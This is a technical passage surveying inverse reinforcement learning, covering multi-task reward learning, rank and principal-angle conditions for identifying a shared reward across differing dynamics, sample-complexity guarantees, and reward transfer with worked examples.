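### What the other tasks contribute

MPG's success rate averaged 81.2% across nine tasks, compared with 40.7% for the best of nine other methods. MPG's average was still 24.7 percentage points higher when the best alternative was chosen separately for each task, which nobody could do in advance. MPG came first on every task except the maze, where a method that used no data from other tasks reached 96.0% and MPG reached 94.1%. The maze's layout and goal never changed, so data from other tasks could help less.

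PEMIRL averaged only 11.0%. Liu and Zhang attribute this to PEMIRL dividing a fixed amount of practice among all the tasks, when only one task mattered. The comparison may also exaggerate PEMIRL's weakness, because the other methods began with a policy copied from the target demonstrations, which PEMIRL's design did not allow. PEMIRL also assumes that all tasks share the same dynamics, but the robot-arm tasks had different dynamics.

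In Liu and Zhang's results, behavioural cloning on the target demonstrations alone averaged 37.2% over the nine tasks. A version that also trained on off-target demonstrations from the other tasks, and received a demonstration as an extra input, averaged 40.7%. The average gain was small, but scores on individual tasks rose or fell by much more.

| Task | Cloning, target data only | Cloning, with the other tasks' data |
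|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | 38.0 | 69.0 |
| Unlocking a door | 28.7 | 61.4 |
| Opening a drawer | 30.5 | 57.2 |
| Pulling a lever | 44.5 | 34.7 |
| Maze | 53.6 | 15.4 |
| Block stacking | 22.0 | 0.4 |

The version of cloning with more data did better on four of the nine tasks and worse on five. The two largest losses were in the maze and in block stacking, where the tasks look almost identical until the agent has to choose a goal, so a policy that makes too little use of the demonstration will go to the wrong place. The results are only suggestive, because the two versions also used the demonstration differently and the success rates varied widely between seeds.

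The clearest evidence is that performance dropped, as described earlier, when Liu and Zhang left out the other tasks' demonstrations. With so few target demonstrations, the classifier was of little use unless it also learned from the other tasks. Each part of the reward was useful on its own, and the two together consistently did better than either.

This ablation may understate the contribution of the other tasks. Liu and Zhang also use recordings from those tasks to pre-train $p$, treating the states in them as far from the expert's. During practice, the program also adds a state to the expert's set when the classifier is confident enough that the robot's step was correct. What the classifier learned from other tasks therefore also affects the second part of the reward.

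Liu and Zhang also added the second part of the reward to GAIL, without any data from other tasks. This improved performance on three of five tasks, by up to 20% on sliding a plate, but MPG did better on all five. This gap suggests that the off-target data helps. However, GAIL needed 200 target demonstrations on the robot-arm tasks before the addition helped consistently, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the data helps when the learner has only five target demonstrations.

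MPG's main weakness as a way to recover a reward is that the reward is tied to the policy it was trained with. MPG works because it keeps training its classifier on the policy's latest steps, so it can correct the classifier's errors as they appear. Liu and Zhang also tested a classifier that they trained only on recorded demonstrations and then froze. It averaged 14.6%, and they explain that the robot's policy could exploit its errors to earn a high reward without completing the task. MPG therefore suits someone who wants one robot to learn one task in one place. MandRIL or PEMIRL would be better for someone who wants a description of the goal that another robot could use, provided that they can simulate the other tasks.

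## Same reward, different dynamics: can the reward be determined?

If the experts share the target's reward and differ only in their environments' dynamics, the learner no longer has to assume that tasks resemble one another. To see how much the experts' behaviour can reveal about the reward, suppose we know each expert's policy exactly, as if from unlimited demonstrations. This removes sampling error, so any remaining uncertainty arises because different rewards can explain the same policies.

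### One policy, many rewards

The formula of Cao and colleagues for the rewards that fit a policy follows from the equations for a soft-optimal expert. With temperature $\lambda$, the expert's policy satisfies $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Substituting the definition of $Q$ and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

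To see why the policy leaves $V$ undetermined, put any numbers $v(s)$ in place of $V(s)$ and call the resulting reward $r_v$. Under $r_v$, the soft maximum over actions is

$$\lambda \log \sum_a \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\big[r_v(s,a) + \gamma \textstyle\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\big]\Big) = v(s) + \lambda \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = v(s)$$

because the probabilities sum to one. So $v$ satisfies the equation that defines the soft-optimal value function for $r_v$. That equation has only one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1, which makes $v$ the value function and $\pi$ the soft-optimal policy. Each choice of $v$ gives a different reward, and any two of these rewards differ by potential shaping.

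Cao and colleagues trace the problem to $Q$. An expert's preference for an action reflects both its immediate reward and the value of what follows, and we can't separate the two using a single policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the result from finite to continuous states and actions, where the reward can also change freely on events with probability zero under the expert's policy.

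### A second environment adds equations

Now suppose that another expert has the same reward and temperature but faces dynamics $T^2$ instead of $T^1$. Each policy gives its own formula for the reward. Setting the two formulas equal gives

$$\Big[v^1(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T^1(s' \mid s,a)\,v^1(s')\Big] - \Big[v^2(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T^2(s' \mid s,a)\,v^2(s')\Big] = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^2(a \mid s)}{\pi^1(a \mid s)}$$

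There is one such equation for each state and action, and the unknowns are the $2|S|$ values in $v^1$ and $v^2$. The usual free constant in the reward always leaves at least one degree of freedom. Rolland and colleagues prove that the experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when this is the only one. If $T^i_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, and there are $k$ actions, the condition is

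$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma T^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1$$

Cao and colleagues had already stated an equivalent condition in terms of value functions, but the rank is much easier to check. It depends only on the dynamics and the discount factor, so a designer can compute it before recording any demonstrations.

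The equations also provide a partial test of whether the experts share a reward. A grid with 100 states and four actions gives 400 equations, of which at most 199 are independent. If the experts have different rewards, their policies will usually make the equations inconsistent, so no shared reward will fit. The test can't detect every difference, because potential shaping of either expert's reward leaves both policies unchanged.

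### Two rooms with slippery moves

Take two rooms, A and B, with the actions "stay" and "swap" and a discount factor of 0.9. In the reliable rooms, each action always works. In the slippery rooms, it has the opposite effect 20% of the time. The stacked matrix is

| Room and action | $v^1(A)$ | $v^1(B)$ | $v^2(A)$ | $v^2(B)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.1 | 0 | 0.28 | −0.18 |
| B, stay | 0 | 0.1 | −0.18 | 0.28 |
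| A, swap | 1 | −0.9 | 0.82 | −0.72 |
| B, swap | −0.9 | 1 | −0.72 | 0.82 |

To find the rank, we look for changes to the values that alter both formulas for the reward by the same amount. Let $D_1$ be the change in $v^1(B) - v^1(A)$, and $D_2$ the change in $v^2(B) - v^2(A)$. Subtracting the row for A from the row for B gives $0.1 D_1 = 0.46 D_2$ for "stay" and $1.9 D_1 = 1.54 D_2$ for "swap". Both equations hold only if $D_1$ and $D_2$ are zero, so the only possible change is to add the same constant to all four values. The rank is therefore 3, as the condition requires.

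Suppose the expert's true reward is 1 in B and 0 in A, with a temperature of 1. She chooses the action that should put her in B with probability 0.71 in the reliable rooms and 0.63 in the slippery ones. The logarithms of the odds are 0.90 and 0.54. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ now stand for the actual gaps in value between the rooms, the two formulas for the extra reward in B must agree for each action:

$$\text{stay:}\quad 0.90 + 0.1 D_1 = 0.54 + 0.46 D_2$$

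$$\text{swap:}\quad -0.90 + 1.9 D_1 = -0.54 + 1.54 D_2$$

The only solution is $D_1 = D_2 = 1$. Both sides of both equations then equal 1, so the solution correctly makes B worth 1 more than A, whichever action the expert takes.

Demonstrations from the reliable rooms alone fit any value of $D_1$. Setting it to zero gives a reward for the actions themselves, as if the expert enjoyed swapping when in A and staying when in B. Someone with that reward wouldn't mind slipping, and would still choose those actions with probability 0.71 in the slippery rooms. The expert's probability falls to 0.63 there, which is the evidence that she cares where she ends up.

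Not every second environment helps.

| Pair of environments | Rank | Reward determined? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable rooms and slippery rooms | 3 | Yes |
| Reliable rooms twice | 2 | No |
| Drift towards A and drift towards B, with actions that have no effect | 2 | No |

The drifting rooms come from an example in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024). In one environment, the next room is A with probability 0.75 whatever the expert does, and in the other this probability is 0.25. The expert can't influence where she goes in either environment, so she chooses actions uniformly at random whether she likes A or B. A second environment is useful only if it changes what the expert's actions do.

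### Computing the reward in larger environments

Once the rank condition holds, recovering the reward is a problem in linear algebra:

1. Subtract the logarithms of the two policies to get the right-hand side of the equations.
2. Solve for $v^1$ and $v^2$ by least squares.
3. Put $v^1$ and the corresponding policy into the formula for the reward.

The pseudocode in Rolland and colleagues' paper needs two corrections. Its last step reverses the signs of the value terms, contradicting the paper's theorem. It also inverts a matrix that has no inverse because of the free constant, so a program should use a pseudoinverse instead.

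Rolland and colleagues tried the method on randomly generated dynamics with 18 states and five actions. The rank was the required 35 in all 100 trials. They also used a 100-state grid on which the agent moves to a random neighbouring cell with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. The reward depended on both the cell and the direction of movement, with penalties of up to 30 for moving right. The method recovered this reward up to a constant. These tests used exact policies computed from the true reward, so they confirm the algebra but don't show how many demonstrations a learner would need.

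### Discount factors, deadlines and rewards for places

The experts' dynamics need not differ if their patience does. In the reliable rooms, an expert with a discount factor of 0.25 heads for B with probability 0.56 instead of 0.71, because the future reward matters less to her. An expert who liked the actions themselves would not change. For two experts with the same dynamics and different discount factors, the rank condition reduces to

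$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} T_{a_1} - T_{a_2} \\ \vdots \\ T_{a_1} - T_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = |S| - 1$$

Cao and colleagues tested this on a random problem with 10 states and five actions. Starting from six random points and using only the policy for a discount factor of 0.95, their program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly, but none was the true reward. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the program recovered the true reward up to a constant every time, apart from small numerical errors.

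The same condition applies to a single expert whose reward depends only on the state. In the reliable rooms, if we know that "stay" and "swap" earn the same reward in A, then $D_1$ must be 1, even without the slippery rooms. However, a state-only reward does not always remove the ambiguity. Suppose that every action in a day state leads to a night state, and every action in a night state leads back to a day state. Then adding 1 to all the day rewards and subtracting $1/\gamma$ from all the night rewards does not change the expert's behaviour.

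A deadline can also replace a second environment. On her last step, an expert compares only immediate rewards, plus any known final reward. One step earlier, she also considers what comes next, so the change in her policy isolates the value of future rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that this determines an unchanging reward up to a constant in some common cases. For example, a deadline after $d+1$ steps is enough if moves are deterministic, the expert can remain in the starting state, and she can reach every state within $d$ moves. In the reliable rooms, two steps are enough. The learner needs many short trajectories, because it must estimate the policy at each distance from the deadline.

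### Transfer without full identification

A learner that only needs good behaviour in one target environment can tolerate some ambiguity in the reward. After it observes two experts, the remaining possible rewards differ from the true reward only by changes that are potential shaping in both experts' environments. If every such change is also potential shaping in the target, all these rewards lead to the same behaviour there, so the learner can use any of them.

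Rolland and colleagues turn this into another rank condition. Let $M_{12}$ be the stacked matrix for the two experts, and let $M_{123}$ be the matrix after adding the equations that a third expert in the target would supply. Transfer succeeds for every reward that fits the two experts exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}(M_{123}) = \operatorname{rank}(M_{12}) + |S|$$

The third expert would add $|S|$ unknown values. If the rank rises by exactly $|S|$, her equations would fix those values but rule out none of the remaining rewards. If the rank rises by more, her behaviour would contradict some of the remaining rewards, so those rewards would give the wrong policy in the target.

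This is zero-shot transfer, but the learner must know the target's dynamics to check the condition and to compute a policy. When the condition holds, the suboptimality is zero.

The experts in the drifting rooms leave the reward for being in each room completely undetermined. This does no harm in a third environment where actions again have no effect. In the reliable rooms it does harm, because a reward for being in A fits both experts and would keep the agent in the wrong room.

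A designer who doesn't know the target's dynamics in advance gains little from the weaker condition. According to *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), general transfer to new dynamics is possible only if the learner recovers the reward up to a constant. The weaker condition is most useful when the designer knows which part of the dynamics will vary, for example when only the discount factor changes. Two experts with different discount factors are then enough to predict behaviour under any third discount factor, provided that one action's transition matrix commutes with those of all the other actions. An action that leaves the state unchanged always meets this requirement, because its transition matrix is the identity.

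*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) similarly relaxes the goal. It studies a learner whose own actions create different environments for a soft-optimal follower. The learner seeks a weaker, strategic form of identifiability rather than the follower's exact reward.

### What the expert cannot influence

In some problems, no number of experts can determine the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, a part of the state that changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. Weather is a typical example, as are market prices for a small investor.

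Suppose a sailor gets a bonus of 5 on every windy day. She can't affect the weather, so the bonus adds the same expected amount to every policy and has no effect on her choices. The same is true in a windier harbour, so her behaviour gives no evidence about the bonus, however many harbours we observe. In general, if the agent can't affect a variable with $m$ possible values in any of the environments, its behaviour leaves at least $m$ numbers in the reward undetermined, counting the overall constant.

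For the same reason, the ambiguity is harmless wherever the agent can't control the weather. It would matter if the agent could choose its harbour, because the agent would need to know whether windy days are good or bad.

Rolland and colleagues tested such a case on a windy grid with 400 states (100 positions times four wind directions). At each step, the wind pushes the agent one extra cell. The experts had the same reward but faced different probabilities for the wind directions. Adding experts reduced the ambiguity until there were four, and more made no difference. The experts still did not determine the reward, but four were enough to compute the best policy for a new wind distribution.

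They conjecture that the number four comes from the number of wind directions. This is plausible because any distribution over four directions is a weighted combination of four sufficiently varied ones, so a fifth expert's dynamics add little new information. If this is right, an exogenous variable with 50 values might require about 50 experts who face different distributions.

### An investment model and the gain from known features

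Rolland and colleagues' other exogenous example is a standard model of a firm. Its 400 states combine 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of productivity. The firm chooses how much to invest, while productivity fluctuates by itself. The two observed firms differed only in the volatility of productivity, 0.02 for one and 0.04 for the other. The stacked matrix had rank 552, far below the 799 needed to determine the reward.

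The 20 levels of productivity account for only 20 of the 248 numbers that a rank of 552 out of 800 leaves free. Capital accounts for some of the rest. It responds to investment in the same way in both environments, so any potential that depends only on capital gives the same shaping term in both, and we cannot recover that term from behavior in either. To learn how the firm values capital for its own sake, we would have to observe a firm whose capital responds differently to investment.

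The condition held for a third firm with a volatility of 0.6, fifteen times that of the closer observed firm, and the recovered reward still gave the right policy there. But capital responded to investment in the same way as in the observed firms, so this test doesn't show that the reward would transfer to a firm whose machinery wears out faster.

Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of $d$ known features removes much more of the ambiguity, because a shaping change matters only if the features can express it. Rolland and colleagues add the weights to the list of unknowns. If some combination of features is constant, the extended matrix must have rank $2|S| + d - 1$. Otherwise, it must have rank $2|S| + d$, and the learner then recovers the reward exactly, with no free constant.

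The firm example used three features: output, capital after depreciation, and investment. The true weights were 1, 1 and −1. The extended matrix had rank 803, which equals $2 \times 400 + 3$, and the method recovered the weights exactly.

This success probably depends on the program rounding capital to 20 levels, which presumably produces the full rank. In the model's equations, next year's capital $k'$ is the sum of the second and third features, and this year's capital $k$ is a multiple of the second, so the shaping change $k - \gamma k'$ is a combination of these two features. Adding it to the reward leaves behaviour unchanged at every volatility, so if capital were continuous, these firms could not determine the weights on capital and investment. Firms with different discount factors would remove this ambiguity without relying on rounding.

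The layout of an environment also affects how much a list of features helps determine the reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids that have the same two features, white and grey cells, in different arrangements. A learner taught in one grid learns a reward that works in both, while a learner taught in the other is left with a larger set of possible rewards, some of which fail in the first grid. The results differ because the routes available in each grid allow different trade-offs between white and grey cells.

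### When the dynamics are estimates

The rank test is sensitive to small errors in the estimated dynamics. If we estimate the same environment twice from separate recordings, the estimates will differ slightly, and this difference alone can raise the rank from 2 to 3. We would then wrongly conclude that the experts determine the reward.

Rolland and colleagues avoid this by using the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix, which measures how far the matrix is from losing another rank. (Their theorem calls it an eigenvalue, but the proof uses singular values.) If each estimated transition matrix is within $\epsilon$ of the truth in spectral norm, the true environments satisfy the rank condition whenever

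$$\sigma > \epsilon \sqrt{2|A|}\,\max(\gamma_1, \gamma_2)$$

For the reliable and slippery rooms, $\sigma$ is 0.2, so $\epsilon$ must be below 0.11. Estimating every transition probability to within 0.055 is enough. If the slippery rooms slipped only 1% of the time, the rank would still be 3, but $\sigma$ would fall to about 0.013 and the probabilities would have to be accurate to within about 0.004. Since the number of samples needed grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, that accuracy would take roughly 200 times as much data.

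Errors in the policies have a similar effect. Cao and colleagues recommend checking the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest, because a high ratio means small errors can greatly change the recovered reward. The ratio is about 12 with 20% slips and about 200 with 1% slips. Environments that barely pass the rank test can therefore be nearly useless with finite data.

### What depends on the soft-optimal expert

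All these equations use the expert's action probabilities to measure how much better one action is than another. If the learner assumes the same wrong temperature for both experts, the error only rescales the recovered reward and does not change the best policy.

A difference in temperature between the experts is more serious. Suppose an expert likes the actions themselves and doesn't care about the rooms, but her temperature rises from 1 to 1.67 in the slippery rooms, perhaps because she is tired. She will choose her favourite actions with probability 0.71 in the reliable rooms and 0.63 in the slippery ones, exactly like the expert who likes room B. A learner that assumes equal temperatures will fit her choices perfectly but infer the wrong reward.

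Rolland and colleagues generalize too far when they argue that their condition also holds if the expert's bonus for randomness is a strongly convex function other than entropy. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that a single policy may not determine the reward, even up to potential shaping, under other bonuses such as sparse Tsallis entropy, or when the expert has to respect constraints. Sparse bonuses allow an expert to give some actions a probability of zero. The policy then shows that those actions were not good enough, but not how bad they were. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore require a bonus that keeps every probability above zero.

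A strictly optimal expert reveals still less. She always heads for room B, in both the reliable rooms and the slippery ones, and an expert who liked the actions themselves would do the same. The rank is still 3, but it no longer matters because the policies give inequalities instead of equations. To separate these two rewards, we would need an environment that changes which action is best, such as one that exchanges the effects of "stay" and "swap".

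Cao and colleagues note that, within one environment, a reward that is positive for each chosen action and zero for every other can explain any strictly optimal policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines the further difficulty of ties. If two routes are equally good and the expert always takes the left one, her behaviour also fits a reward under which the right one is worse.

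The known positive results for strictly optimal experts need stronger assumptions. Amin and Singh show that a learner free to choose the environments can determine a state-only reward up to scale and an added constant, often with only a few environments. The rank condition has no equivalent for a fixed pair of environments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect guarantees like theirs to be hard to get for strictly optimal experts without restricting the possible rewards.

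## Estimating a shared reward from limited data

The linear algebra in the previous section requires the experts' exact policies, but a learner working from recordings can only estimate them. As a result, some pairs of environments that pass the rank condition are useless without hundreds of thousands of recorded choices.

### One reward, separate dynamics

Suppose there are $K$ environments, and expert $k$ supplies $N_k$ trajectories. The learner fits one set of weights $\theta$, but solves the soft-optimal equations separately for each environment under its own dynamics. If $\pi_{\theta,k}$ is the resulting policy in environment $k$, the log-likelihood of all the data is

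$$L(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{N_k} \sum_t \log \pi_{\theta,k}\big(a_t^{k,j} \mid s_t^{k,j}\big)$$

The fitting procedure is ordinary feature matching, except that in each round the program compares feature counts separately in every environment, multiplies each difference by $N_k$, and adds the results before updating the weights.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) analyse a version without the multiplication by $N_k$. An environment with 20 trajectories then has as much influence as one with a thousand, so noise in the small sample gets too much weight. Adding log-likelihoods instead weights each trajectory equally.

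Pooling is right here because the true reward maximises the expected log-likelihood in every environment, so it also maximises the sum. When the experts' rewards differ, as with gold and silver, no single reward maximises the expected log-likelihood in every environment.

### Merged and mislabelled dynamics

When the trajectories are pooled, each environment keeps its own dynamics. In the two-room example from the previous section, the expert got a reward of 1 for each step in room B. She headed there with probability 0.71 in the reliable rooms but only 0.63 in the slippery ones, which showed that she liked being in room B rather than pressing the buttons that led to it.

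If the learner has equal amounts of data from both and treats it all as coming from the reliable rooms, it infers a single expert who heads for B with probability 0.67. That probability is consistent with any difference in value between the rooms, so the data no longer provides evidence about that difference.

Swapping the labels is worse. If the learner labels the slippery recordings as reliable and the reliable ones as slippery, the equations have an exact solution, but it is the wrong reward. It gives −1 for each step in B, plus 1.44 for pressing whichever button leads to B in the reliable rooms. If the buttons later exchange their effects, the best policy for this reward stays in A forever, whereas the best policy for the true reward goes to B. Starting from A, the suboptimality is 9, which is the best policy's entire return under the true reward. Larger environments have many more equations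 than unknowns, so swapped labels would usually produce a visibly poor fit.

The learner should use the dynamics the expert believed she faced. If nobody told her that the second pair of rooms was slippery, she would head for B with probability 0.71 there too. A learner that used the true dynamics would then wrongly infer that she liked the buttons and did not care about the rooms.

### Why passing the rank test is not enough

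Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show the weakness of the rank test by slightly changing the drifting rooms example, in which the expert's actions had no effect. In the environment that drifts towards room B, one action taken in room A now raises the probability of staying there by $\beta$. Any $\beta$ above zero satisfies the rank condition.

Suppose $\beta = 0.01$, the discount factor is 0.9 and the temperature is 1. An expert who gets 1 for each step in B takes this action in A with probability 0.498, and an expert who gets −1 takes it with probability 0.502. The learner would need to see about 50,000 choices in A to tell the two experts apart with any confidence.

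The mistake can be expensive in a new environment. Suppose one button in A leads to B, the other leads nowhere, and B has no exit. The soft-optimal policy for the reversed reward loses about 4.81 out of a possible 16.2, counting the bonus for randomness. (The formula printed in the paper describes a slightly different environment, but the reported loss matches this one.)

### Principal angles

A better measure is how much the ambiguities of the two environments differ. We can represent a reward as a point with one coordinate for each state-action pair. In each environment, the reward changes that amount to potential shaping form a subspace, which contains every change that the expert's behaviour cannot rule out. Principal angles measure how much the directions of two such subspaces differ.

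Adding a constant is a shaping change in every environment, so the smallest principal angle is always zero. The next angle, $\theta_2$, matters for identifying the reward. If it is zero, some change other than adding a constant is shaping in both environments, and the rank condition fails. If it is small but not zero, some such change is shaping in one environment and almost shaping in the other, so ruling it out takes a lot of data. The angles can be computed before collecting demonstrations, using a singular value decomposition and the dynamics and discount factor.

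The two rooms show how much the angle matters. Suppose the learner knows that the reward has at most two parts, an amount $R$ for each step in B and an amount for pressing the button that leads to B in the reliable rooms. The true value of $R$ is 1, and the true amount for pressing the button is 0. The table gives approximate standard errors for $R$ when the learner has 1,000 choices from the reliable rooms.

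| Second environment | $\theta_2$ | Error with 1,000 choices there | Error with 20 choices there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips 1% of the time | 0.6° | 5.5 | 28 |
| Slips 20% of the time | 13.6° | 0.27 | 1.3 |
| Buttons exchanged | 84° | 0.05 | 0.28 |

Twenty choices with the buttons swapped are about as informative as a thousand choices in the slippery rooms. With a 1% slip rate, matching that precision would take about 420,000 choices in each environment.

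### Guarantees for two experts and for one

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turn the angle into a guarantee. Suppose that under the recovered reward, each of two experts loses at most $\hat\varepsilon$ compared with the soft-optimal policy. Then in any environment with the same states and actions, the policy for the recovered reward loses at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

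under the true reward. Both losses include the bonus for randomness. The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma$ describe how strongly behaviour responds to changes in the reward.

The proof is mostly geometric. Because the first expert is near-optimal, the recovered reward must lie in a narrow strip around the true reward and the rewards that shaping can produce from it. The second expert confines it to another strip. The overlap is a small region around the true reward if the strips cross at a wide angle, but a long sliver if they are nearly parallel. A reward at the far end of the sliver can fit both experts and still be badly wrong.

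The angle contributes a factor of 2.2 with the buttons exchanged, 71 with 20% slips and about 40,000 with 1% slips. The other constants make the bound's numerical value too large to be useful. In the two rooms, with a discount factor of 0.9, a temperature of 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, they multiply $\hat\varepsilon$ by more than $10^{16}$, even without the angle's factor. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and note that they describe the worst case. The bound is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for deciding when to stop collecting data.

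With more than two experts, the guarantee uses the pair with the widest angle. This can understate how much a varied collection helps. Five environments might each resolve a different part of the ambiguity and together determine the reward, even if no pair does.

A single expert can be enough if the target is similar to her environment. In that case the guarantee is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{2}{\eta} \max\left\{ \frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\; D^2 \sin^2\theta_{\max} \right\}$$

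where $D$ is the largest distance between two rewards that the learner considers possible, and $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the expert's environment and the target. More demonstrations shrink only the first term. For an expert in the reliable rooms, $\sin^2\theta_{\max}$ is 0.0001 if the target slips 1% of the time and 0.055 if it slips 20% of the time.

A designer therefore wants wide angles between the experts' environments, but a narrow angle between an expert's environment and the target. Demonstrations from a near copy of the target are useful because the remaining ambiguity does little harm in the target, but they contribute almost nothing towards finding a reward that works in every environment.

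### How many demonstrations

In the 2024 analysis, the number of demonstrations needed from each expert grows in proportion to

$$\frac{K \log(|S||A|/\delta)}{\hat\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. Halving $\hat\varepsilon$ takes four times as many demonstrations. Combining this with the guarantee for two experts, moving from 20% slips to 1% slips would multiply the data requirement by about 310,000.

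That is probably too pessimistic. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2026 that the squared error in the weights falls at a rate of $1/n$. If the model of the expert is correct, the same rate holds for the expert's loss under the recovered reward, so halving the loss takes only twice the data. At this rate, moving from 20% to 1% slips would take about 560 times the data, close to the factor of 420 in the two-room calculation. They also drop the earlier requirement that every policy visit every state with some minimum probability, but their proof covers only a single environment. The loss for several environments is a sum of terms with the same form, so a similar rate seems plausible, but it does not follow directly from their theorem.

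Their analysis also shows which directions in weight space have the most remaining error. With deterministic dynamics and a correct model, the variance of the estimated weights along a direction is roughly the temperature divided by the product of the number of trajectories $n$ and the curvature of the loss in that direction. The curvature is high where changing the weights changes the expert's behaviour a lot. With 100 trajectories and a temperature of 1, the standard error is 0.1 where the curvature is 1, and 1 where the curvature is 0.01. A second environment helps by adding curvature in directions where the first has little.

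In 2024, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested how the second principal angle affects transfer on a windy grid. Two experts faced wind of equal strength from different directions, and the learner received between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each. Stronger wind widened the angle, and the recovered reward transferred better both to a new wind direction and to a windless grid where the actions had swapped effects. This supports the theory's main prediction, but even the smallest dataset was far larger than a handful of trajectories.

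### One source and one target

Once the learner has a reward, it still has to find a policy for the target, and errors in the reward carry over to that policy. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies this step. The learner has expert demonstrations from one source environment and recordings from the target that contain no rewards and need not come from an expert. The target recordings show only how the target environment responds to actions.

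Two environments that differ in this way do not resolve the ambiguity, because only one of them has an expert. Hao and colleagues remove it by assuming that the learner already knows the average reward in every state under a chosen "anchor" policy. In their medical test, the anchor is to give no treatment. A wrong assumption about the anchor would bias both estimators they compare.

The sequential estimator recovers the reward from the source, holds it fixed, and then solves for the target's action values. The coupled estimator fits the source and target equations together. With perfect data they give the same answer, but an approximate solution to the source equation affects them differently.

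Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the amounts by which the source and target equations fail to hold. Near the solution, the coupled estimator behaves as though it used a corrected target equation:

$$\tilde b_2 = b_2 + (I - \Pi_\mu)(I - \gamma_1 P_1)^{-1} b_1$$

Here $P_1$ averages over the next state and the anchor's next action in the source. The inverse maps the residual of the source equation to the error in the source values that caused it. Applying $I - \Pi_\mu$ to that error subtracts the anchor's average in each state and gives the error in the reward.

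A one-variable example shows the effect. Suppose the source equation is $q = 1 + 0.9q$, whose solution is 10, and the program stops at 10.5. The two sides of the equation then differ by only $1 + 9.45 - 10.5 = -0.05$, but the error in $q$ is 0.5, and the sequential estimator passes all of it on to the target. The coupled estimator divides −0.05 by $1 - 0.9$ to get −0.5, which cancels the error.

Coupling can't correct a mistake in the equation itself. If poor data had led the learner to use 0.89 instead of 0.9, the same correction would give 9.09, the exact solution of the wrong equation. If the sequential estimator solves its source equation exactly, $b_1$ is zero and coupling has no first-order advantage. An exact solution is worth trying first when the source is small enough to fit in a table.

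Both estimators need target recordings that include the states and actions the best target policy uses. The coupled estimator also needs them in the source demonstrations, because it uses errors in the target to adjust the fit in the source. If the best target policy spends 10% of its time in a state that makes up 0.1% of the source data, the ratio that enters the bound is at least 100. The sequential bound has a similar condition on the overlap between the two datasets. Hao and colleagues do not claim that coupling does better in every finite sample, because the coupled estimator has to solve a larger problem.

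The experiment compared the methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight combinations of treatments. The target differed from the source in its dynamics, discount factor and temperature. The learner had 25,000 episodes from the target and, in the hardest case, 2,500 from the source expert. Each episode was 20 steps long. The table gives mean squared errors and the value lost for a target temperature of 0.05.

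| | Sequential | Coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the source reward | 5.63 | 4.76 |
| Error in the target's action values | 5.41 | 3.17 |
| Error in the target's state values | 83.4 | 6.74 |
| Value lost by the policy | 0.171 | 0.168 |

Coupling cut the error in state values by 92% but reduced the value lost by less than 2%. At a temperature of 0.2, the value lost fell by about 4%, from 0.0595 to 0.0570. These reductions were probably small because a policy depends only on how the actions in a state compare, so an error that raises all their values equally doesn't change the policy. Coupling is therefore much more useful for predicting how well patients will do than for choosing a treatment policy.

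Another variant started from the sequential solution and learned a joint correction. Its policy was as good as the fully coupled one, but its reward error was 18.6, more than three times the sequential estimator's. A reward fitted jointly with one target can evidently produce a good policy for that target and still be a poor choice for a third environment.

### Neural-network rewards for changed dynamics

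A robot with continuous joint angles has no finite table of states from which to compute principal angles. Designers of neural-network rewards instead assume that certain things stay the same across environments, and build those assumptions into the network or its training.

Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine did this in AIRL, published in 2018. Their classifier scores a move from state $s$ to $s'$ with two networks:

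$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The terms in $h$ have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb the part of the score that depends on the source's dynamics. The learner then discards $h$ and transfers $g$. Since $g$ depends only on the state, it cannot assign a reward to pressing a button, which was the mistake in the rewired rooms.

This works if the true reward also depends only on the state, which excludes a penalty for using fuel or effort unless that use is part of the state. The dynamics must also connect any two states by a chain in which each pair of neighbours can directly follow the same earlier state. The alternating day and night states of the previous section fail this condition. Even when both conditions hold, AIRL's networks may not find the right reward from limited data, as Gleave and Habryka's retraining failures showed.

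*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses a different weakness. A reward trained to separate expert states from other states tends to be high along the demonstrated routes and low everywhere else, so a robot that starts somewhere new can't use it to tell which way to go.

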